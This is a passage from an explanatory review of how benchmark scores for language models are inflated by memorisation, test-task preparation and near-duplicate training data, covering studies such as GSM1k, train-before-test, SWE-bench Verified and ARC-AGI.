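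The prompt also affected the gaps. DeepSeekMath 7B scored 18.7% on GSM8k with the standard prompt, 3.1 points below its GSM1k score. When the prompt's worked examples came from elsewhere, it scored 76.0% on GSM8k, 6.4 points above its GSM1k score. The 18.7% may be so low because the automatic marking rejects correct answers in an unexpected format. Broadly the same model families scored lower on GSM1k than on GSM8k under both prompts, so the pattern across a family is better evidence than any one model's gap.

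### The link to memorisation

A language model assigns a probability to any piece of text, and it usually assigns a higher one to text from its training data. Zhang and colleagues therefore measured how probable each model found the GSM8k test questions. Their measure was the average log-probability per character:

(1/*c*) · Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *c* is the number of characters in the text, and each term is the log-probability of the next piece of text given everything before it. Models that assigned the questions higher probability tended to have larger gaps, with a rank correlation of 0.36 (*p* = 0.03). This moderate correlation supports memorisation as one cause among several.

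Some models did not fit the pattern. The Llemma models showed almost no gap, although their developers, who published the training data, had found a few GSM8k problems in it. Math-Shepherd had one of the largest gaps but did not assign the questions an especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that scored each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that these scores gave it information about the correct reasoning.

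*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* also suggests that some developers collected training data resembling the benchmark, or chose the final version of a model by its benchmark score, which is adaptive overfitting. Similar training data can produce a gap between GSM8k and GSM1k scores only if it helps more with GSM8k.

### What a gap can detect

Suppose a model's score has three parts. Base ability (*B*) is what it would score without any preparation for the test. Category preparation (*P*) is what it gains from practice on the published topics and formats. Memorisation (*M*) is what it gains from having seen the published questions. Then:

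Public score = *B* + *P* + *M*

Private score = *B* + *P*

Gap = *M*

With 60 points from base ability, 20 from preparation and 8 from memorisation, the model scores 88 on the public benchmark and 80 on the private copy. The 8-point gap reflects only memorisation, because the 20 points from preparation are in both scores.

| | Base ability | Preparation | Memorisation | Public | Private | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
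| Model 1 | 60 | 20 | 8 | 88 | 80 | 8 |
| Model 2 | 80 | 0 | 8 | 88 | 80 | 8 |
| Model 3 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 80 | 0 |

Models 1 and 2 have identical scores, although Model 2 did no preparation. If preparation does not carry over to untested categories, Model 1 could be 20 points weaker there. Model 3 has no gap, but a quarter of its score comes from preparation. Separating *B* from *P* requires a different comparison, such as giving every model the same practice before the test.

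The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The two sets are equally difficult. If the private questions cost Model 3 an extra 8 points, it would show a gap of 8 without any memorisation. If they were 8 points easier for Model 1, its gap would disappear.
- Preparation helps equally with both sets. Practice on reworded GSM8k problems might help more with GSM8k, and the difference would look like memorisation.
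- The private questions have not leaked. Testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Scale AI kept some extra problems out of GSM1k in case this caused a leak.
- Developers have not tuned the model to the public scores. If they have, the gap includes adaptive overfitting too.
- The testing conditions are the same for both sets, and there are enough questions to keep sampling error small.

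The parts also do not add up so simply when accuracy is high, because a memorised answer helps only with a question that the model would otherwise get wrong. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share *f* of the public questions, chosen at random, and its accuracy on new questions is *q*. Then:

*M* = *f* · (1 − *q*)

Model 1 scores 80% on the private set, so a gap of 8 points would mean it had memorised 40% of the public questions. Memorising the same 40% would add only 2 points to the public score of a model that scores 95% on the private set.

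If memorisation caused the entire gap between each model's GSM8k and GSM1k scores, Yi-6B-Chat had memorised about 12% of GSM8k and Math-Shepherd about 29%, although Yi-6B-Chat had the larger gap. GPT-4o scored 92.9% on GSM1k and had a gap of 0.2 points. Memorising a quarter of GSM8k would have given it a gap of about 1.8 points, which is within the margin of error. The small gaps of the leading models therefore show that their public scores were not much inflated, but the models may still have been trained on GSM8k problems.

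Zhang and colleagues reached a similar view from Mistral's models. Mistral Large was the only one without signs of a drop, and they doubted that the company had cleaned the training data for that model alone. They thought it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems whether or not it has seen them.

### One batch of questions, split in two

The Model Context Protocol is a standard that lets AI models find and use external tools such as search engines and databases. *MCP-Atlas* (Bandi, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,000 tasks that require such tools and splits them at random into a public and a private half. The public half includes a worked solution for each task and the facts that a correct answer must contain. A model passes a task if another language model judges that its answer covers at least 75% of the required facts.

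Bandi and colleagues tested 20 models, and all but Kimi K2.5 did better on the public half. The gaps ranged from −0.8 points for Kimi K2.5 to +9.6. They clustered by developer, averaging 8.4 points for OpenAI's models, 5.2 for Google's, 4.8 for Anthropic's and 3.8 for open-source models.

Even a random split can leave one half easier than the other. At a pass rate of 65%, close to the average here, the 95% margin of error for the difference between two halves of 500 tasks is about 6 points. Every model took the same two halves, so if the public half happened to be easier, most gaps would be positive. Nineteen positive gaps are therefore much weaker evidence than they appear.

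An easier public half alone would not explain why OpenAI's gaps were more than 3 points larger than Google's. Models from one developer may have trained on the same leaked tasks, but they may also share strengths that suit the public half. Bandi and colleagues treat the gaps as a reason to investigate, not as "direct evidence of memorization", because the comparison covers few models and the groups differ in size.

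One way to resolve this would be to measure the gap before any model could have seen the public problems. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026) did this in *GIM* with 820 reasoning problems, 615 of which they later published. In one problem, a historian presents a letter dated 1955 and asks where the meeting it describes took place. The letterhead has a ZIP code, but ZIP codes did not exist until 1963, so the meeting probably never happened. All 820 problems were private when the team tested 22 models in 47 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model could do before answering. Any difference in scores between the 615 problems and the other 205 must therefore come from the problems or from chance.

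Patel and colleagues compared estimates of ability instead of raw scores, using item response theory, a method from educational testing. The method estimates the difficulty of each problem along with the ability of each model. In their version, the expected score, converted to a log-odds scale, is

*a*(*θ* − *b*) + *γ*

where *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the problem's difficulty, *a* is how sharply the problem separates stronger models from weaker ones, and *γ* is the leniency of the judge. A model that faces harder problems can thus get the same ability estimate from a lower score.

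The public and private ability estimates correlated at about 0.97 across the 47 configurations. A uniform gap between them would not lower the correlation, but the estimates were also close in value. The median difference was 0.13, and 95% of differences were below about 0.45, on a scale where the whole leaderboard spans about 3 units.

The difficulty estimates come from models that had not seen any of the problems, so a later model that has memorised public problems should get a higher ability estimate from the public part than from the private part.

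Patel and colleagues plan to review any model whose two estimates differ by more than twice the standard error of the difference. This rule may flag too many models. The overall estimates have margins of about ±0.05. If the margins grow as usual with fewer problems, the threshold is about 0.12, and roughly half of the configurations with no prior exposure to the problems would exceed it.

### How SWE-bench Verified lost its value

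SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can repair real software. The model receives a bug report from one of 12 open-source projects and the code from before the repair. It passes if its changes satisfy the project's tests, which it cannot see. In August 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems selected by software engineers, and developers widely adopted it as a measure of progress in coding.

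OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified by 23 February 2026, when it published *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities*. The article describes an audit of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not consistently solve. In 59.4% of them, the tests or the problem description had serious flaws. For example, some tests required a function name that the bug report never mentioned, so they rejected working repairs.

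The other reason was contamination. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each problem. Each could reproduce the original repair or exact details of the problem description for some problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so for one problem when given only its identification number. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) also cites research by Liang and colleagues, who found that leading models reproduce the benchmark's repairs far more often than comparable code from elsewhere.

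The two faults made each other worse. The flawed problems in the audit make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The best reported score was 80.9%. A model that remembered the original repair could still pass a flawed test, because it would know the unstated function name. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. OpenAI did not estimate how many points contamination had added to the scores, so its evidence shows that *M* was above zero but not how large it was.

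OpenAI recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) as a replacement. This benchmark has three parts:

| Part | Problems | Source | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 731 | Open-source projects | Published |
| Commercial | 276 | Private code from startups | Private, with published scores |
| Held-out | 858 | A different set of projects, chosen to mirror the public part | Private, kept for future checks on overfitting |

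A lower score on the commercial part than on the public part would not by itself show memorisation, because the startups' code may be harder to work with. The held-out part is a closer match to the public part, though it also comes from different projects.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) reports that the best score on the public part rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In February, OpenAI found fewer signs of contamination there than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model reproduced a complete repair word for word. In April, its announcement of GPT-5.5 noted that AI companies had seen evidence of memorisation. In July, OpenAI found that about 30% of the public problems were faulty and withdrew its recommendation.

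Scores on the 858 held-out problems over the same eight months would help show how much of the 57-point rise came from memorisation, but not how much came from preparation. *SWE-rebench* (2025) points out that developers often use subsets of SWE-bench to tune the software that prompts a model and checks its work. Similar tuning for SWE-Bench Pro could raise scores on the held-out problems too.

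## Giving every model the same practice: the test-task experiments

Practice for a test's published categories raises a model's private score as much as its public one, so comparing the two scores can't reveal it. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) gave every model the same large amount of practice before testing it, so they didn't have to work out how much each had already practised. If one model had led another only because it was better prepared, its lead should disappear.

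### Older and newer models

The study covered 56 language models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters (the adjustable settings inside a model). All were base models, trained to predict the next piece of text but not separately trained as chatbots. The benchmarks were GSM8K and MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions, mostly at college level.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers began to report methods that bring training closer to testing. The Qwen team mixed instructions and answers into its training text, and the StableLM 2 team rewrote some of its text to look more like question answering. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 tried different mixtures of text and compared the resulting benchmark scores. Moving the dividing date by a few months did not change the findings.

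Newer models might also score higher because their developers used more computing power. The team estimated each model's pretraining compute, the number of arithmetic operations in its main training run, as 6 × parameters × pieces of training text. A model with 7 billion parameters and 300 billion pieces of text needs about 1.3 × 10²² operations. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

*A* = α · max(0, log *C* − *t*) + θ*N* + *r* + ε

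Here *A* is accuracy, *C* is compute, and *r* is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% for MMLU. Below the threshold *t*, accuracy stays at *r*, and above it accuracy rises with the logarithm of compute at a rate α. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. θ, the number of interest, is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.

Before the MMLU test, every model trained on the same set of about 100,000 questions from the training sets of other multiple-choice benchmarks, and before GSM8K on the same set of about 600,000 mathematics problems. Each model went through the material three times. This extra training on a specific task is called fine-tuning.

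### The lead before and after practice

Before the shared practice, newer models led by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 points on GSM8K. Afterwards, the difference was small and not statistically significant on either benchmark. Older models, some of which started at the level of guessing, had improved much more than newer ones, as one would expect if the newer models had already had similar practice.

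The team also recreated the lead by training copies of older models on the practice material. These copies led the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. After both groups received the full practice, this lead disappeared too.

The GSM8K result can still be read in two ways, because working through 600,000 mathematics problems may teach a model arithmetic as well as the style of the test. If the newer models led because they were better at arithmetic, the practice could have improved the older models' arithmetic too. The experiment therefore shows that practice can close the gap between older and newer models, but it doesn't show that the gap came only from familiarity with the test.

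### Why secret questions would not have helped

For MMLU, the team could separate knowledge from familiarity with the format. The usual multiple-choice prompt contains the question and four lettered options, and the model picks one. A cloze prompt contains only the question, and the tester checks which of the four answers the model gives the highest probability as a continuation.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense, using both cloze and multiple-choice formats. Newer models had no significant lead in the cloze format but a large one in the multiple-choice format. On MMLU, switching to the cloze format removed their lead. Memorised answers should have helped in both formats, so leaked questions are an unlikely explanation. The newer models were better at answering multiple-choice questions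 but did not necessarily know more.

A model can learn to handle multiple-choice questions without seeing any from the test. If only MMLU's subjects and format had been public from the start, and its questions secret, developers could have trained their models in the same way, and the newer models would still have scored higher.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

An emergent ability is one that small models appear to lack and larger models suddenly show. Performance on MMLU seemed to be an example, since the older models did no better than guessing until their compute reached about 10²² operations, the scale of Pythia 6.9B. After practice on 64,000 examples, improvement began at about 6 × 10²⁰ operations, roughly a seventeenth as much compute and the scale of Pythia 410M. A straight line relating accuracy to the logarithm of compute explained 63% of the variation before practice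 and 95% after.

One rival explanation is that all-or-nothing marking can make steady progress look abrupt. But the jump on MMLU remained when the team used the Brier score, which gives credit for the probability a model assigns to the right answer. Much of the apparent jump therefore came from the larger models' ability to cope with the format, and a secret version of MMLU would have produced the same jump.

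### What equal practice repairs

Suppose that practice for a category is worth 19 points to an unprepared model and nothing to a model that has already had it. Three models take a private test:

| Model | Base ability | Earlier preparation | Private score | Private score after equal practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 19 | 69 | 69 |
| B | 50 | 0 | 50 | 69 |
| C | 60 | 0 | 60 | 79 |

Model A comes first on the ordinary test, but Model C is the better starting point for anyone willing to train it. In the real study, equal practice moved models by an average of 7.7 places in the GSM8K ranking and 4.8 in the MMLU ranking. One model moved 21 places on GSM8K. Equal practice also reduced the apparent progress since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of compute to about a sixth of its original size.

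Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They trained each model separately on each benchmark's practice questions, which produced 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then compared the benchmarks' model rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The average τ across pairs of benchmarks rose from 0.51 before practice to 0.74 after. Leaving ties aside, this means that two benchmarks ranked a pair of models in the same order, on average, about 76% of the time before practice and 87% after.

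Given this agreement, a model that does well after practice in one category will probably do well after practice in another. But every model had prepared for both benchmarks, so the results don't show how a model performs in a category it hasn't practised. Equal practice makes comparisons between models fairer, but it doesn't measure their accuracy in untested categories (A_out).

The adjusted score also measures a specially trained copy, which may differ from the model people use. In the final version of their paper, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) accept that ordinary testing is still useful for judging a model as released.

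### Closed models and missing practice material

To fine-tune a model, an evaluator needs either access to its weights (the parameter values set by training) or a training service run by its developer. Some commercial developers do not make fine-tuning easy. The 2025 version of the paper blames them for this and argues that the method gives developers another reason to allow fine-tuning. Until they do, outsiders can't apply the adjustment to those models.

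Putting a few worked examples in the prompt is a weak substitute for equal practice. The original study gave each model five examples before every question, and the newer models still led by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. If a model's weights are closed, its developer could run the equal practice itself, but readers would have to trust its account. Even with open weights, the shared material might not be enough for a model to catch up with one whose developer has a much larger private collection of similar problems.

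Many benchmarks also come without practice questions, and the choice of substitute affects scores. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four collections. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection.

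A proposed method needs only one solved example. The model first practises on that example until it can handle the format. It then attempts each test question many times without seeing the correct answer, and training rewards the answer it gives most often. Changing the initial example altered the MATH500 score by less than one point. In one comparison, the method took 6.6 times as long as ordinary testing, while fine-tuning on a large collection took about 32 times as long.

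Training on the test's own questions could make the model fit those specific questions. To check this, the pair trained several models on half of MATH500, tested them on both halves, and found nearly equal scores. The method does not suit programming, where correct answers can look quite different from one another and a majority vote is a poor guide. It also requires access to the model's weights.

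### Training on the same problem in other words

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "semantic duplicate" for a training example that poses the same task as a test question, or a more general version of it, but shares none of its wording. A model that learns to solve one can solve the other. For example, one programming benchmark includes the task of flattening a nested list, and the team found a different program for the same job in a model's training data.

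The team searched the training data of Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish that data. They covered all the data from the later stages of training and a 1% sample of the much larger pretraining text. To find the closest matches to each test question, they used software that turned each text into a list of numbers reflecting its meaning. A language model then judged whether the matches were real duplicates.

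Every question in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate in the training data, as did 76% of the questions from CodeForces, a programming competition site. The CodeForces figure is probably too low, because the team checked only the 100 closest matches to each question in each set of training data. Standard filters mostly look for shared wording, and no single one removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates. Keeping the test questions secret would not have prevented this kind of overlap, since someone can write an equivalent exercise without seeing the test.

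To measure the effect, Spiesberger and colleagues split three benchmarks in half. They wrote new duplicates of the questions in one half, had a stronger model write out solutions, and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the result. They then tested it on the original questions from both halves and on a different benchmark. MuSR contains questions about long stories such as murder mysteries, and ZebraLogic contains logic puzzles. The ranges cover different ways of writing the duplicates.

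| Benchmark | Before | Questions with duplicates | Other questions | Different benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0% | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | TrueDetective: from 28.3% to 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9% | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | ARC-Challenge: from 50.1% to 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | HumanEval: from 55.3% to 67.0% |

On MuSR, training on duplicates of half the questions raised accuracy by about 20 points on both halves, so comparing the halves would not have revealed the effect. Training on texts that resembled MuSR questions without duplicating them barely changed the score, so a shared topic alone did not explain the gain. On ZebraLogic, the duplicates hardly helped, and one version lowered the score by more than 8 points.

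A second experiment used a more realistic number of duplicates. The team estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given MBPP question, so they fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples that included four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. After ten passes through the data, the models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher on the other 125 MuSR questions than models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from the model without duplicates getting worse. The number of duplicates may also be too high for MuSR. Duplicates made up 5% of the training examples in the experiment, but the team found no natural duplicates of MuSR questions in the data they searched.

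Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain shallow if it extends to other questions in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that the gains don't extend to related benchmarks is weak. Olmo 3 scored close to chance on TrueDetective, so a modest improvement in solving mysteries might not have shown up there, and ARC-Challenge tests science rather than logic puzzles. HumanEval, another set of Python exercises, was the most suitable comparison, and its score rose by 11.7 points, more than the MBPP score did. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and recommend comparison benchmarks on which the model already scores well above chance.

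### How much practice carries over

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), from researchers at Apple, tests the same question more broadly. The researchers ranked web pages by their similarity to the practice questions of chosen benchmarks and trained models on the highest-ranked pages. The models below have 7 billion parameters and were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens.

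| How the researchers chose the text | Average on ten common benchmarks | Average on 39 others |
|---|---|---|
| A general quality filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| Similarity to the ten | 66.5 | 44.2 |
| Similarity to the 39 | 65.0 | 46.4 |

Compared with the general filter, choosing text for the ten benchmarks raised the average score on those ten by 1.7 points and lowered it on the others by 2.1. If we take both averages at face value, the trade is worthwhile only if the ten benchmarks represent more than about 55% of what matters. Leaked questions did not cause the gain, because in a smaller experiment it made almost no difference whether the researchers matched pages to the practice questions or to the test questions.

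Training on text chosen for a narrower test had larger side effects. In shorter training runs, a model trained on text chosen for WinoGrande, a test of language understanding, scored 27.7% on MMLU, which is close to chance. A model trained on text chosen for MMLU scored 53.0%.

Broad preparation did better. The model trained on text chosen for the 39 varied benchmarks scored 65.0 on the ten benchmarks not used to choose the text, while a model trained on unselected text scored 63.3. Performance on those ten changed little as the number of target benchmarks rose to about five, then improved steadily as more were added. So the effect of preparation on untested categories depends heavily on how varied the preparation is.

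### The case for practising

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues do not regard training on the test task as malpractice. A base model only continues text, and developers are supposed to turn it into the model people want, one that answers questions and solves problems. They write, "What's an unfair advantage for some may be the feature of others." If such training raises accuracy in school arithmetic by 19 points, a customer with similar problems gets 19 more correct answers in every hundred, regardless of how the model improved.

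They also doubt that anyone could detect or prevent the practice. They compare it with altitude training for the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which is 2,340 metres above sea level. Runners who had trained at altitude were better prepared. The organisers did not ban altitude training, and it became normal.

An unprepared model's score can also be too low. Wang and Heckel tested models on naming the patient's illness in medical cases. Practice raised MedGemma's score from 69.4% to 86%, although the method gave it the correct answer to only one example. The first score was low partly because the task was unfamiliar, so in this case the score after practice may better reflect what the model knows.

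If developers prepare models for every common task, it may hardly matter how models cope with unfamiliar ones. Spiesberger and colleagues accept this as a valid and fundamental objection to their own project. They reply that developers should then say openly that they no longer keep training and test material strictly apart, and that even very good coverage of known tasks may not be equivalent to handling new ones.

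The defence holds when the claim is about the tested category, the user's questions resemble the test in both format and topic, and the user gets the same prepared model. A publisher that wants a model to check multiple-choice quizzes can benefit from everything the newer models learned about that format. But a library that wants open questions answered should not pay extra for the newer models' 7-point lead on MMLU, because that lead disappeared when the questions were asked without answer options.

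It also fails when someone uses the score as evidence of a broader ability. Wang and Heckel studied mathematics models that developers had fine-tuned to reason better. In the published results for one group of 7-billion-parameter models, the fine-tuned versions beat their common base model by an average of 27 points. After all the models had equal practice, the difference almost disappeared. Customers using the fine-tuned models as released would still have benefited from the 27 points, but the gain was poor evidence that the new training methods had improved reasoning. Models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, were an exception and kept a consistent lead.

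In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo traces many arguments about benchmarks to a similar confusion between two uses of a score. A benchmark can guide researchers towards better models without certifying that any of them is ready for a particular job.

### Hardt on rankings and absolute scores

In a book on benchmarks published in October 2026, Hardt treats rankings of models, rather than their individual scores, as the main scientific product of benchmarks. The remade image tests fit this view, since accuracy fell while the order of the models hardly changed. In an essay about the book, Hardt adds the example of ImageNot, a collection of noisy web pictures designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. Every design had received the same training, a condition that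 researchers try to restore for language models by giving them equal practice.

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview published ten days after the book, describes Hardt's view that benchmarks are fundamentally broken "but not unfixable". The essay names unequal preparation as one of the main faults and equal fine-tuning as the remedy. Hardt asks whether one would prefer a worse student who prepared well for the exam or a better student who prepared less. An employer who plans to train the student further should choose the better student, but one who needs exactly the examined work done tomorrow might reasonably choose the better-prepared one.

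Equal practice does not solve every problem with rankings. When a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, adding a few weak models can change the order of the best ones. A ranking also doesn't show how good the models are. A hospital could use one to choose between two diagnostic models, but if both miss one serious illness in five, the hospital may not want either.

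## ARC-AGI: secret puzzles in a known format

Practice helps on most benchmarks because their questions resemble one another. François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles so that practice would help as little as possible. Each puzzle has its own rule that the solver must work out from a few examples. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, holds yearly contests scored on private sets of puzzles, but the puzzle format has been public since 2019.

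### A puzzle and its rule

A puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, typically three, with up to 30 × 30 cells in ten colours. In every pair, the same rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver then sees a new input grid and has two attempts to produce its output.

The easy example in *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper on a puzzle-solving program, is a public training puzzle on 9 × 9 grids. Each red cell gains yellow cells at its four corners, each blue cell gains orange cells above, below and on both sides, and cells of other colours stay as they are. AI models usually receive the grids as numbers, with 0 for black, 1 for blue, 2 for red, 4 for yellow and 7 for orange. A smaller grid with one red and one blue cell would change like this:

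| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 4 0 4 0 0 7 0 |
| 0 2 0 0 0 1 0 | 0 2 0 0 7 1 7 |
| 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 4 0 4 0 0 7 0 |

A person comparing the two grids would notice that the original cells have not moved and that the new ones surround them in two different patterns. From this pair alone, the pattern could depend on a cell's colour or its position. Another pair, with the red cell somewhere else, would show which. Remembering the rule would not help with the next puzzle, which might require completing a symmetrical picture.

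Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) write in *ARC Prize 2025* that the benchmark's defining characteristic is that nobody should be able to prepare for any of its puzzles in advance. Solvers need only basic ideas such as objects, counting and simple geometry, which children typically acquire before age four. Two people who tried the original private puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the format but made the rules more complex. It has four sets:

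| Set | Puzzles | Who can see them |
|---|---|---|
| Public training | 1,000 | Anyone |
| Public evaluation | 120 | Anyone |
| Semi-private | 120 | Unpublished, but the organisers send them to AI companies' servers when testing commercial models |
| Private | 120 | Unpublished, and used only to score contest programs that run offline |

These sizes come from *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*. Chollet and colleagues list only 400 training puzzles, the ones carried over from ARC-AGI-1. The semi-private puzzles could leak, but the private ones should be safe. With 120 puzzles, the Hoeffding margin is about 12 points.

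### Overfitting without a leak

In December 2025, when ARC Prize (2025) announced that year's contest results, it argued that models were overfitting ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 even though the test puzzles were secret. Chollet and colleagues repeated the argument in January 2026.

Reasoning models, which write out many intermediate steps before answering, can adapt what they have learned to somewhat different problems if they know enough about the general domain. A model trained on a great deal of public material can therefore do well on private puzzles it has never seen, if they closely resemble the public ones. Chollet and colleagues call this knowledge overfitting.

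The ARC Prize Foundation (2026), in *ARC-AGI-3*, explains how a developer could produce enough practice material:

1. Ask a model to invent new puzzles in the ARC format.
2. Have the model solve them, and check the solutions automatically.
3. Train the model on the reasoning it produced, then repeat.

The process can produce millions of puzzles. How well they cover the private set depends on how many rules the private puzzles could follow. Suppose each rule combined two of 200 basic operations, such as reflecting a shape or filling a gap, in a particular order. There would be 200² = 40,000 possible rules, and a million practice puzzles would cover each one 25 times on average. A private puzzle could then look new and still follow a rule the model had practised. With four operations per rule, there would be 1.6 billion rules, and a million puzzles would cover fewer than one in a thousand.

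"Overfitting" is a loose word for this, since the practice does make a model better at ARC puzzles. The practice Chollet and colleagues describe is training on the test task, which the benchmark's makers had hoped to rule out.

### The colour codes

The organisers support the argument with reasoning from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, which they were testing on ARC puzzles. It reads in part: "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." They had sent the model grids of numbers, and their instructions did not mention ARC or any colours. In ARC's colour scheme, 3 is green and 6 is magenta.

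Luck is an unlikely explanation, because matching ten colours to ten digits at random would get both 3 and 6 right only one time in 90. The usual colour codes for computer terminals don't explain it either, since they use yellow for 3 and cyan for 6. The model was almost certainly trained on ARC material and could recognise the format from the numbers alone.

A model can become familiar with the format without special preparation. The 800 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 had been online since 2019, and a model trained on enough of the web could have learned the colours from them or from programs that display them. The fragment doesn't show that Gemini was trained on large numbers of puzzles, or that its score would have been lower without them. Chollet and colleagues believe the familiarity helps models solve the puzzles, but they say they cannot measure by how much. They also cannot tell whether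 developers caused it deliberately.

Replacing the digits with unfamiliar symbols and seeing whether scores fall would measure how much a model depends on ARC's notation. This test could miss the effect of practice on the rules themselves, especially if the developer had shuffled the colours during training.

### An openly prepared winner

NVARC, a team from the chip maker NVIDIA, won the 2025 contest. It made heavy use of artificially generated puzzles to train a model with 4 billion parameters. The program also kept training during the test, using the example pairs of the puzzle it was trying to solve. It scored 24.03% on the private puzzles, the best result among 1,455 teams, and the runner-up scored 16.53%. Winners have to publish their solutions, so anyone can see how NVARC prepared.

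NVARC achieved its score on unseen puzzles and within the rules. The score measures what the program could do after its developers had studied the format and supplied practice for it. In Chollet's terms, this is evidence of system-centric generalisation but not of developer-aware generalisation.

CompressARC gives a rough idea of what a program can do without practice puzzles. It starts from random settings and trains only on the puzzle it is solving. It scored about 4% on ARC-AGI-2. NVARC scored 20 points higher, but that difference doesn't measure what it gained from practice, because its model also has about 50,000 times as many parameters and works differently. CompressARC's designers also knew the puzzle format, so even the 4% partly reflects preparation.

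Scores rose quickly over the following year. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that Yi-Chia Chen won the 2026 contest with 91.25% on the private puzzles and that three other teams also passed 85%. According to ARC Prize, the best verified score among commercial models rose from 37.6% in December 2025 (Claude Opus 4.5) to 95.8% in November 2026 (GPT-6.2).

Faisal reports that a model with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the contest's public leaderboard. That is close to Opus 4.5's score a year earlier, though the puzzles may have been different. A model that small is unlikely to have much ability outside the format, so a score this high may reflect narrow skill rather than general reasoning.

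### Changing the format

The organisers' remedy was a new format, ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026. It consists of 135 turn-based games. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in 16 colours and, depending on the game, can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover both the goal and the rules. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the player needs. For each level completed, it is

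level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

where "human actions" is a benchmark figure from people playing the game for the first time. A cap limits the credit for beating it. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human benchmark gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many would get 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so completing only the first level at human speed gives 1/15, or 6.7%.

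The 25 public games are for demonstration. Another 55 are semi-private and 55 are fully private, and the designers deliberately made these harder than the public games and different from them. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Practising on the public games therefore gives developers less direct help with the private ones than in ARC-AGI-2, where the sets were much more alike.

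Before the release, the foundation examined how far preparation for some games carries over to others. It gave hired researchers only three public games from which to build harnesses, the software that passes a game to a model and manages its memory, and then tested the harnesses on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another, a difference that an average over all the games would have hidden.

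The foundation therefore leaves harnesses built for ARC-AGI-3 off its official leaderboard. It aims to report models that have not been specially prepared, so that the score reflects developer-aware generalisation. The organisers can enforce this for software outside the model. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper also counts training the model itself on thousands of similar games as overfitting, but the organisers have no way to check whether a company has done this.

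### From under 1% to 100%

In March, the best commercial model scored 0.50%. These are some of the scores on the semi-private games since then:

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
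| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The standard-setup figures for Gemini 4 Argon, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra come from Faisal.

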